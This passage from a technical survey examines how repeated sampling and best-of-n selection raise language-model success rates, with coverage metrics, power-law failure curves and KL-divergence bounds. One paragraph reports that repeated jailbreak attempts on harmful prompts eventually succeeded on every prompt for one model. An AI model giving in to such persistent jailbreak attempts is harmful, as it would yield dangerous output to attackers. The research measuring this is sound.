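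This lower bound uses a reward built for the purpose, which may have little to do with the actual task. As with the coverage coefficient, if the comparison policy always uses one particular wording, the profile may be close to 1 for any practical *N* even when best-of-*N* nearly always succeeds. A bad coverage profile may therefore only mean that the comparison policy was a poor choice, although a good one does guarantee success with a perfect scorer.

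With "base model given success", a bad profile does imply a shortfall on the task. If a problem has *p* ≤ 1/*N*, all *N* draws fail with probability at least (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which is at least one quarter for *N* ≥ 2. Best-of-*N* therefore falls short of a policy that is always right by at least a quarter of the profile at *N*.

The training data can be a useful comparison policy even if most of its answers are wrong. Suppose the data answer every prompt correctly 10% of the time, and the base model's profile relative to the data is 1% at *N* = 100. A chain rule in the appendix then shows that the profile relative to the data's correct answers is at most 10% at *N* = 1,000. Both the number of samples and the bound on the uncovered share grow by a factor of ten, the inverse of the data's success rate.

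### The likelihood quantile

Cover@τ and the coverage profile take a probability and return a share of prompts. The likelihood quantile Q(ε), from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), instead takes a share ε of prompts to give up on and returns the probability of a correct answer that the remaining prompts reach. Formally, Q(ε) is the supremum of the values α for which at most a share ε of prompts have a correct-answer probability of α or less.

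In the example, Q(0.4) = 0.1, so the six problems left after setting aside the four hardest each have *p* of at least 0.1. Q(0.2) is 0.001, so a user who wants to give up on only a fifth of the problems needs on the order of 1,000 draws for the hardest remaining problem. Q(0.1) is 0 because more than a tenth of the problems have *p* = 0.

When each prompt has exactly one correct answer, as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume, the likelihood quantile is the inverse of the coverage profile, with 1/*N* as the probability. Real prompts usually have many correct answers. If a model gives each of 100 correct solutions a probability of 0.003, its success probability is 0.3, but a quantile based on one designated solution would use 0.003. The inverse relationship holds again if the quantile uses the total probability of all correct solutions.

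Their estimated quantile for the language model Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 benchmark is 0 for small ε, both before and after post-training. These zeros presumably represent success probabilities too small to detect.

### Effective support

Wu and colleagues apply a threshold to answers instead of prompts. They define a model's effective support on a prompt as the set of correct answers with probability above 0. For a softmax model, this would include almost every correct answer, so they replace 0 with a small cutoff ε and call the result the empirical support. The cutoff is meant to match what sampling can detect. With 8,192 samples, one of their budgets, seeing only failures rules out any *p* above about 0.04% at the 95% confidence level.

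When support is measured, all reasoning traces that lead to the same verified outcome count as one answer. Without this grouping, the support would usually be empty, because a single long string almost never has a probability above a usable cutoff. If each problem has only one correct final answer, the grouped probability is *p*, and the share of prompts with any support is Cover@ε, apart from prompts where *p* equals ε exactly. If a problem has several correct final answers, each is in the support only if its own probability passes the cutoff. A prompt with *p* = 0.01 spread evenly over 100 correct answers therefore has no support at ε = 0.001, although a few hundred draws would probably include a correct answer.

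All of these measures also work for graded rewards, with S(*t*) replacing *p* for a chosen target reward *t*. The choice of target can change which model looks better.

### Why the average improves so slowly

On a single problem, the chance that all *n* draws fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The average failure rate over a benchmark often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law in which it is roughly proportional to *n*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*. With *b* = 0.5, each halving of the failure rate takes four times as many samples.

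Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slow fall in the average failure rate to the hardest problems. Let *p* be the chance that a single draw solves a given problem. After *n* draws, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with *p* far above 1/*n* and has probably failed on those with *p* far below it. The remaining failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with *p* below 1/*n*. Drawing ten times as many samples lowers this threshold by a factor of ten. If there are enough problems at every level of difficulty, each tenfold increase removes only a fixed fraction of the remaining failures.

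To make this exact, suppose the share of problems with *p* ≤ *x* is close to *A* × *x*ᵇ when *x* is small. The density of success probabilities near zero is then *Ab* × *p*ᵇ⁻¹, and the failure rate is the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ times this density. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) solves the integral by substituting *z* = *np*. For large *n*, (1 − *z*/*n*)ⁿ approaches *e*⁻ᶻ, a factor of *n*⁻ᵇ comes out of the integral, and the result is

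failure rate ≈ *A* × Γ(*b* + 1) × *n*⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function. *A* × *n*⁻ᵇ is the share of problems with *p* ≤ 1/*n*, which is the coverage profile at *n*. Γ(*b* + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1 when *b* is between 0 and 1, so in this range the failure rate nearly equals the coverage profile. In the simplest case, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is exactly 1/(*n* + 1).

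Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this kind of distribution near zero. They checked the explanation on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, with the Pythia models, and on 159 harmful prompts used in repeated jailbreak attempts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception. Its average failure rate fell faster than a power law because it had no group of extremely resistant prompts, and the attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget.

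A finite benchmark can follow a power law only over a limited range of draws. In the ten-problem example, leaving out the failures on the two impossible problems, the failure rate is 0.519 after one draw, 0.262 after 10, 0.127 after 100 and 0.037 after 1,000. It roughly halves with each of the first two tenfold increases. By 10,000 draws it is below 0.00001, because even the problem with *p* = 0.001 is almost certain to be solved. A straight line fitted to the early results on a logarithmic plot would miss this drop.

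### The ceiling from impossible prompts

The two problems with *p* = 0 keep pass@*k* below 0.8 in the example, however large *k* becomes. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result in *When More Sampling Hurts*, that pass@*k* rises toward 1 minus the share of prompts with *p* = 0. They also prove that, for *k* of at least 2, a model whose *p* varies between problems has a lower pass@*k* than a model with the same average *p* but no variation. This is because adding probability to an easy problem prevents far fewer failures than removing the same amount from a hard problem causes.

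Sampling cannot show whether *p* is zero or just tiny, so the estimated failure rate depends on how researchers treat problems with no successes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalyzes public data with 10,000 samples per problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed every time on 87 of 140 programming problems from the CodeContests benchmark. Treating these as true zeros gives an average failure rate of 71.3% at 1,000 draws. A standard correction, which assigns each of them a success probability of about 0.00005, gives 67.8%.

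### Estimating the spread from samples

Cover@τ can be estimated by drawing *k* answers per problem and counting the problems on which at least a share τ are correct. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) points out that when τ is 1/*k* or lower, a problem passes as soon as one answer is correct, so the estimate uses the same event as pass@*k*. With 20 samples and τ = 0.05, a problem with a true success probability *p* of 0.01, a fifth of the threshold, has an 18% chance of passing, and one with *p* = 0.1, twice the threshold, has a 12% chance of failing. Cover@τ therefore separates reliable success from luck only when there are many more than 1/τ samples per problem.

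The coverage profile relative to the training data is harder to estimate, because the probability of each answer under the process that produced the data is usually unknown. One exception is when a model is trained to imitate a teacher model whose probabilities are available. *TailSFT* (2026) substitutes pass@*k* at large *k*, but pass@*k* measures success on the task rather than agreement with the data.

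Adding more problems does not make up for having few samples on each. Singh and Singh prove that, except in special cases, *n* samples per problem determine pass@*k* only up to *k* = *n*, even with an unlimited number of problems. This is because very different distributions of the success probability *p* can produce exactly the same distribution of success counts. For *n* = 64, they construct a finite set of success probabilities that no amount of such data could distinguish from an even spread between 0 and 1. As *k* grows, the failure rate, 1 − pass@*k*, falls as a power law for the even spread but eventually falls exponentially for the finite set.

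For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, 16 samples per problem would be consistent with failure rates at 1,000 draws that differ by a factor of more than 2,600. With 64 samples, the range narrows to about 3%. Forecasts beyond the number of samples can still be useful, but they depend on an assumption about how many problems have very small success probabilities, and the samples provide the least information about those problems.

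## How much probability do trained models put on correct answers?

Setlur and colleagues found that about a quarter of a model's correct answers to MATH benchmark problems met the anti-concentration threshold, both on easy problems, where accuracy was above 0.3, and on hard ones, where it was below. They sampled answers from a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on MATH, kept the correct ones, and scored each with the token-budget reward, which is higher the sooner the solution appears. The threshold was the reward needed to match the best policy within an average χ² divergence of κ = 0.5 from the base model.

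Wrong answers score 0 and never reach the mark, so c, the share of all samples that reach it, is about 0.25 times the accuracy. This makes c 0.2 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.04. Setlur and colleagues give this product in their main text, but their plot caption gives c as roughly 0.25, which would be right only if every sample were correct.

Neither number shows that the condition holds on every prompt, as it must. Setlur and colleagues pooled the answers within each group of problems and used a standard deviation averaged over the group. If half the problems in a group have half of their correct answers beyond the mark and the rest have none, the pooled share is a quarter, but c is 0 on half the problems. The hard group may also include problems that the model almost never solves, and on those c cannot exceed the tiny success probability. The test does support the claim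 that correct answers to typical MATH problems vary a good deal in length, with a fair number much shorter than average. How low c falls on the hardest problems depends mainly on the success probability, which researchers estimate by drawing many answers.

### Success rates under repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that pass@*k*, the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* answers, rose roughly with the logarithm of *k*. Pythia-160M, one of the models they tested, has only 160 million parameters and solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, as Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep Guessing?*.

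Newer models need far fewer samples. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) estimated pass@50 for five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. They also searched the MATH test set for problems that each model failed in all 100 attempts, then sampled those problems again.

| Parameters | Pass@50 on MATH500 | Test problems with 0 of 100 correct | Share of these solved in 50 new draws |
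|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 89.2% | 493 | 18.4% |
| 3 billion | 93.8% | 274 | 16.6% |
| 7 billion | 95.9% | 185 | 11.0% |
| 14 billion | 96.0% | 176 | 12.6% |
| 32 billion | 96.2% | 178 | 11.8% |

Even the smallest model found a correct answer to about nine in ten problems within 50 draws. Beyond 7 billion parameters, increasing model size hardly reduced the number of problems that a model failed on all 100 draws. With 50 more draws, the models solved between 11% and 18% of those problems.

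These results depend on the sampling settings. Labiad and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-*p* of 0.95. They criticize an earlier comparison that used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-*p* of 0.5, which discards every token outside the most probable half of the distribution. Those settings made ordinary repeated sampling look weaker than it is.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 answers to each MATH500 problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and 64 from Qwen3-8B, which was trained further for reasoning. They used these answers to estimate each model's likelihood quantiles, which are higher for Qwen3-8B when a large enough fraction of problems is set aside. For small fractions, both estimates are 0 because the hardest remaining problems had no correct answer among the 64.

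Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu take the zeros as a sign that the extra training did not enable the model to solve new problems, but 64 draws are too few to settle this. If training had raised a success probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, all 64 draws would still fail 94% of the time.

In a synthetic task where each prompt had a single correct answer, the same researchers computed that answer's probability exactly, without sampling, by multiplying its token probabilities. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and at the centers of 4 of them the correct answer had a probability below 10⁻¹².

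### What zero successes can show

After *n* failures in a row, the usual 95% upper limit on the success probability *p* is the value at which the chance of such a run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, has dropped to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is about 3/*n*, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. The limit is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.03% after 10,000. Ruling out a success probability of one in a million would take about three million failures in a row. The approximation is a little too high for small *n*, but the exact limit is still loose. Guan and Du drew 16 answers per problem from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and 16 failures are compatible with a success probability as high as 17%.

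If *p* is at the upper limit of 2.3%, a model would have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 128 draws.

Labiad and colleagues selected 1,000 problems from DeepMath, a large collection of hard mathematics problems, on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had given no correct answer in 128 draws. When they drew another 128 answers per problem, the model solved 19.0% of the problems.

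This figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a single batch. When *k* equals the number of samples, the unbiased pass@*k* estimator only records whether any draw succeeded, so it cannot reduce the noise. Labiad and colleagues therefore drew another 1,280 answers per problem, in ten batches of 128. The batches averaged 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Applying the estimator to all 1,280 answers, which averages over every possible group of 128, gave 19.46%.

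Problems with a success probability of about 0.5% per draw are the most likely to go unsolved in the first 128 draws and then be solved in the next 128. At that rate, the model has a roughly even chance of solving the problem in each set of 128 draws. It usually solves much easier problems in the first set, and rarely solves much harder ones in the second.

The results also roughly show how success probabilities are distributed near zero. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after *n* draws follows a power law, *n*⁻ᵇ. Of the problems unsolved after 128 draws, a share 2⁻ᵇ would then remain unsolved after 256. The measured share on DeepMath is 81%, so *b* is about 0.30. The same calculation gives about 0.17 for Omni-MATH 2, a second benchmark, where 1,382 problems passed the filter. With *b* fitted to the results for 128 draws, the power law can predict the results for fewer draws.

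| New draws per problem | DeepMath, measured | DeepMath, power law | Omni-MATH 2, measured | Omni-MATH 2, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.24% | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| 64 | 11.35% | 11.6% | 6.81% | 6.8% |
| 128 | 19.00% | fitted | 11.29% | fitted |

The fit is close on both benchmarks. For comparison, if success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* would be 1 and the second round would solve about half of the problems left unsolved by the first.

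A close fit over this range is still weak support for a forecast. The power law predicts that 1,280 new draws would solve about 52% of the DeepMath problems. An alternative assumes that half of the problems are impossible for the model and the rest follow a power law with *b* = 0.69. Its predictions of 0.27% for one draw and 12.2% for 64 are only slightly further from the measurements, but it predicts about 40% for 1,280 draws.

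Grading errors also matter when successes are so rare. Labiad and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself compare each final answer with the reference answer, and the model accepted 0.23% of the answers. If it mistakenly accepted one wrong answer in a thousand, more than 40% of the apparent successes would be false. The researchers list more robust grading as future work.

A problem that one model almost never solves may be fairly easy for another. On the same 1,000 DeepMath problems, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct solved 26.2% within 128 draws, not many more than the 19.0% Qwen solved. But on the problems each model solved at least once, about 24% of Llama's answers were correct, compared with 1.2% of Qwen's, or one or two in 128. Llama solved some of the problems quite reliably. The comparison favors Llama because the problems were selected based on Qwen's failures.

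### Successes that come from guessing

A model can reach a correct final answer through wrong reasoning. Many MATH problems share a small set of common answers, so a model that produces enough plausible numbers will sometimes be right by chance.

Yona and colleagues tested a guessing baseline that ignores the question and submits the *k* most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set. With *k* = 1,000, the guesses include the correct answer for 73% of the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues used. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reaches 97% with 1,000 samples. Combining only ten samples from the model with 990 guesses reaches 91%.

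To separate sampling from guessing, they rescale the model's result:

(pass@*k* of the model − pass@*k* of guessing) / (1 − pass@*k* of guessing).

This ratio is 1 if the model solves every problem and 0 if it does no better than the guesses. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at *k* = 1,000, it is 0.24/0.27, or about 0.89. It is negative for all eight Pythia models in the comparison, including the 160-million-parameter one, which means that submitting a list of common answers would have worked better than sampling from these models.

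The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because the guesses are all different, while a model often repeats an answer. A negative score therefore does not prove that every success was luck, so Yona and colleagues also read ten responses in which Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, reached the correct final answer. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them.

In one of these problems, Josh and Mike live 13 miles apart and cycle toward each other. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed, and the question is how far Mike has ridden when they meet. Pythia-12B gave the correct answer, 5 miles, but its reasoning was wrong. It multiplied 2 by 5 to get Josh's distance, wrote Mike's distance as 4*x*, and concluded from 10 = 4*x* that *x* is 5.

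Stronger models working on easier problems more often reach correct answers through valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of simpler word problems, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. Both samples are small, but the difference between them is large enough to suggest that the share of correct answers reached by luck varies widely across models and benchmarks.

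Lucky answers like these can greatly inflate an estimate of coverage. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, but only a tenth of those have correct reasoning. In 100 draws, the chance of getting at least one correct final answer is 63%, but the chance of getting at least one that also has correct reasoning is under 10%. Labiad and colleagues graded only final answers, so their 19% may include some lucky answers.

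Guessing did even better on factual questions. Yona and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Gemini models on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a benchmark that asks for facts about people, places and other entities. Their guesses were the most frequent answers to the same type of question in the training set. For large *k*, guessing beat sampling, and a few samples followed by guesses beat both. Some types of question have few possible answers but are very hard for these models. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to such a question, more samples help little, whereas a list of common answers soon includes the right one.

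### How training on text produces coverage

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss that this training minimizes, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(probability) that the model gives to the text. Subtracting the lowest value any model could achieve leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(probability under the data distribution / probability under the model).

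The coverage profile uses the same ratio but measures how often it is at least *N*. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, for *N* above *e*,

coverage profile at *N* ≤ KL divergence / (ln *N* − 1).

A low KL divergence therefore guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is often useless for long answers. The KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. To guarantee that at most 10% of cases are uncovered, *N* would then have to be about 10⁴⁴.

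Coverage can be much better than this bound suggests, because a few badly predicted answers can account for most of the divergence. Chen, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two possible answers. Suppose one answer makes up 0.1% of the data and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the rare answer never appears in training. If it doesn't, the model that fits the training set best gives it a probability of 0, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Still, only 0.1% of cases are uncovered, though best-of-*n* would never return the rare answer.

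The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends the example to general models. It applies to the model that gives the training data the highest probability, and it assumes that the true data distribution is among the models that training could choose. Its bound on the uncovered share falls as the number of training examples grows and, unlike the KL divergence, does not depend directly on answer length. Part of the bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *N*, so coverage improves faster when more samples are drawn.

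Whenever the data distribution gives a training example at least *N* times as much probability as the model does, the model's log-probability for that example is lower by at least ln *N*. If this happened at *N* = 1,000 on 5% of 10,000 training examples, the model would lose about 500 × 6.9, or 3,450, in total log-probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a model can make up only a limited amount of this loss on the other examples, so a model with too many such examples cannot be the one that fits the data best.

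One experiment tested the effect of length with small Transformers trained to find paths through layered graphs. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. In 94% of the problems, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the layers had two usable nodes, and a rule based on node numbers throughout the graph determined which one the training answer used. The models did not learn this rule. The remaining 1% had 16 valid paths, and the training answer was a random one. By the end of training, the KL divergence was roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the coverage profile was about the same at all three lengths.

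An idealized version of the 5% group explains the difference. If a model chooses evenly wherever there are two usable nodes, it finds the required path with probability 1/16 when there are 8 layers and 1/4,096 when there are 24. The group's contribution to the KL divergence triples, from 0.14 to 0.42, but its contribution to the uncovered share cannot exceed 5%. Sampling still becomes much less effective, since a hundred draws would almost certainly find the path with 8 layers but would succeed only about 2% of the time with 24.

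The theorem does not guarantee that coverage improves throughout training. In the paper's other graph experiment, coverage got worse as the model came to favor the more common of two rules. The prompt did contain a clue to which rule applied, which was whether the sum of certain node numbers was odd or even, but the model could not learn which nodes to include in the sum. Even the best model that training could reach therefore differed from the true distribution. Across the saved versions of this model, the KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@*N* about equally well for small *N*, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large *N*.

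Choosing the version with the lowest loss can thus be a mistake if the goal is to sample many answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament instead. They compare each version with every other and count the examples to which the other gives at least *N* times as much probability. They then select the version whose highest count is lowest. This requires only the models' own probabilities, not those of the unknown data distribution. In the graph experiment, the tournament selected versions with better pass@*N* than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

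The training algorithm can affect coverage too. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where only the final layer learns, ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce poor coverage of long answers. Some prompts produce updates that grow with the length of the answer, so training needs a small step size to stay stable, which makes the model learn too slowly from other prompts. Rescaling each update by its size removes this dependence on length. They speculate that Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales updates similarly, may have the same advantage.

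## How far can best-of-n go when the scorer is perfect?

With an exact scorer, best-of-*n* always picks the best candidate it has drawn, so its outcome on a prompt depends only on the number of draws and the base model's reward distribution. Proof checkers and unit tests, which Huang and colleagues include among their examples of a true reward, can come close to this ideal.

Best-of-*n* reaches a reward of *t* unless all *n* draws fall short, so

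P(best of *n* earns at least *t*) = 1 − (1 − S(*t*))ⁿ.

If S(*t*) lies strictly between 0 and 1, this probability exceeds S(*t*) when *n* is at least 2 and rises with every further draw. If every sample earns the same reward, S(*t*) is either 0 or 1 at each *t*, and extra draws change nothing. Best-of-*n* therefore has a higher average reward than a single sample whenever rewards vary. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same result in terms of percentiles. For example, the median reward is at least as high for best-of-*n* as for one sample.

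In the running example, where a model scores 0, 40 or 80 with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the average reward of best-of-*n* is 80 − 40 × (0.5ⁿ + 0.75ⁿ). The average is 30 for one draw, 47.5 for two, 64.8 for four and 77.7 for ten, and it can't exceed 80 however many draws are taken.

### How many samples a reward level takes

To reach reward *t* with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that all draws fall short, (1 − S(*t*))ⁿ, must be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

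*n* ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − S(*t*)).

For small S(*t*), the denominator is almost equal to S(*t*), so the number of samples is about ln(1/δ)/S(*t*). This approximation is always slightly too high, so it is safe to use. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.

| S(*t*) | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.03 | 99 | 152 |
| 0.0003 | 9,985 | 15,349 |

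Raising the chance of reaching a given reward level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more draws. For the same chance of success, reaching a level that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many draws.

With an exact scorer, the user can also stop at the first answer that reaches *t*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this procedure under the name "rewind-and-repeat". It takes 1/S(*t*) draws on average, or about 3, 33 and 3,333 for the three levels in the table. That is roughly a third of the fixed budget for 95% confidence, and the procedure always ends with a good enough answer. But the user has to choose *t* in advance, and an unlucky run can be very long.

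### How the shape of the distribution sets the gain

For right-or-wrong rewards, best-of-*n* can raise the average by at most 1 − *p*.

For a graded reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the best of *n* rewards as *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, where *u* is the reward. The average best reward is *n*/(*n* + 1), so it rises from 0.5 with one draw to 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred, after which more draws can add less than 0.01.

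If rewards follow a normal distribution, the average best reward keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. The result is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. By the same formula, an average of 4 standard deviations would take about 18,000 draws, and 5 would take about two million.

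The next table compares several distributions. Each entry is the average gain over a single sample, in standard deviations of the base model's reward.

| Distribution of rewards | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, *p* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right or wrong, *p* = 0.01 | 0.86 | 6.27 | 9.95 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
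| Exponential (a longer upper tail) | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 |

With *p* = 0.01, the gain is the smallest of any row at ten draws and the largest at a thousand, because high rewards are rare but far above the mean. The standard deviation alone is therefore a poor predictor of the gain at large *n*, which depends mostly on the upper tail.

Li, Qian and Mou examined this tail for a range of prompts and models. The main body of the reward distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a truncated normal distribution. They fitted the tail using a limited number of samples, then predicted the best reward for larger *n*. The fit cannot hold for arbitrarily large *n* if the true reward has a maximum, as a test score does. Mroueh points out that most reward models have no such maximum because they can output any number.

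Some evaluations instead report a win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the base model. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is at most *n*/(*n* + 1). If there are no ties among the *n* + 1 draws, the fresh sample is the best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and the selected answer wins otherwise. The limit is the same for every reward distribution, so a win rate of 99% can accompany a tiny or a huge improvement. Ties lower the win rate. With right-or-wrong rewards and *p* = 0.5, it never exceeds 75%, counting a tie as half a win.

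### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Best-of-*n* leaves the base model unchanged, but the answers it selects follow a different distribution from the model's own. The KL divergence from the base model, averaged over the selected answers, measures the difference.

To calculate it, imagine all possible answers lined up between 0 and 1 in order of reward, each occupying a length equal to its probability. A sample from the base model is a random point on this line, and best-of-*n* keeps the rightmost of *n* points. That point has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single random point has density 1, so the divergence between the two is

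∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The second term is *n* − 1 times the average of ln *u* under the new density, and that average is −1/*n*. For 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, the formula gives 1.40, 3.62 and 5.91.

Many papers used this expression as the exact divergence of best-of-*n*, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. Different points on the line can belong to the same answer, so moving between them doesn't change the output. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* soon returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

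The same thing happens with right-or-wrong rewards when the scorer breaks ties at random. As *n* grows, the divergence approaches ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that a single sample from the base model is correct. This limit is the divergence between the base model conditioned on success and the base model itself.

| Draws | Formula | Actual, *p* = 0.5 | Actual, *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
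| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |

Beirami and colleagues also prove that if all rewards are different and no answer has a probability above *q*, the formula's error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)*q*. With *n* = 100 and *q* = 10⁻⁶, that is about 0.02. Long answers easily meet the probability condition because each exact string is so improbable. Short ones may not. When the researchers asked a Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already substantially wrong at about 20 draws. Mroueh extends the upper limit to rewards with ties, provided that answers with the same reward keep their original proportions.

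The density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds *n*, so best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as probable as it is under the base model. In the terms used earlier, its worst-case coverage coefficient is at most *n*.

### What the distance implies for the reward

A limit on the distance also limits the gain in reward. Mroueh proves that if the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

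gain ≤ σ√(2(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)).

For normally distributed rewards, the bound allows gains of at most 1.67, 2.69 and 3.44 standard deviations with 10, 100 and 1,000 draws. The actual gains are 1.54, 2.50 and 3.24, all less than 10% below the bound. For the evenly spread reward, where σ is about 0.29, the bound becomes less informative as *n* grows. With 10 draws it allows a gain of 0.48, and the actual gain is 0.41. With 1,000 draws it allows 0.99, although the average can rise by at most 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

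The σ in this formula must satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, so it can be larger than the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards with *p* = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.10, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is about 0.33. Using 0.10 would give a limit of 0.27 for 100 draws, well below the true gain of 0.62.

There is a bound that does use the ordinary standard deviation and needs no assumption about the tails. Mroueh shows that the χ² divergence of best-of-*n* from the base model is at most (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). No policy within a χ² distance of ε can gain more than σ√ε, as the analysis of anti-concentration showed, so

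gain ≤ σ(*n* − 1)/√(2*n* − 1).

The limits on the gain are 2.06, 7.02 and 22.3 standard deviations for 10, 100 and 1,000 draws. Rewards with *p* = 0.01 gain 6.27 at 100 draws, which is close to the limit. The gain can therefore grow roughly with the square root of *n* when the upper tail is heavy, at least over some range, whereas with normal tails it grows only with about the square root of ln *n*.

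Later work mostly concerns soft best-of-*n*, which picks one of the *n* draws at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. It approximates a target policy that multiplies each answer's base probability by *e* to the power of reward/λ and rescales the results. This policy has the highest average reward for its KL distance from the base model, and a smaller λ favors high rewards more strongly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-*n* loses at most a fraction *M*/(*M* + *n*) of the target policy's average reward, where *M* depends on λ and the reward distribution. Suppose rewards are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, each draw is right with probability *p* = 0.01, and λ = 0.2. The target policy is then right 60% of the time and *M* is about 59, so the loss is at most 37% of the target's average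 reward with 100 draws and 6% with 1,000.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends the KL bound to soft best-of-*n*, but the extended bound is looser than the one for ordinary best-of-*n*. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a tighter bound that users can estimate from samples. In its numerical examples, the bound stayed close to the exact divergence.

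### Can coordinated samples do better?

Independent draws can produce redundant correct answers, since best-of-n with an exact scorer needs only one. With *p* = 0.01 and 100 draws, the expected number of correct answers is 1, but 37% of batches contain none and 26% contain two or more. A sampler with the same average but exactly one correct answer in every batch would always solve the problem.

Coordination has a strict limit, however, if each sample on its own still follows the model's distribution. Each of the *k* samples is then correct with probability *p*. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. Hence

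P(at least one of *k* samples is correct) ≤ min(1, *kp*).

For graded rewards, S(*t*) takes the place of *p*. The following table compares the limit with independent draws for *p* = 0.01.

| Samples *k* | Independent draws | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% |

The gap between coordinated and independent sampling is largest at *k* = 1/*p*, where independent draws all fail with probability (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) proves that coordination can add no more than this for any given *k*, even if the success probability differs between samples. This limit is 34.9 percentage points for ten samples and is always below 1/*e*, or 36.8 points.

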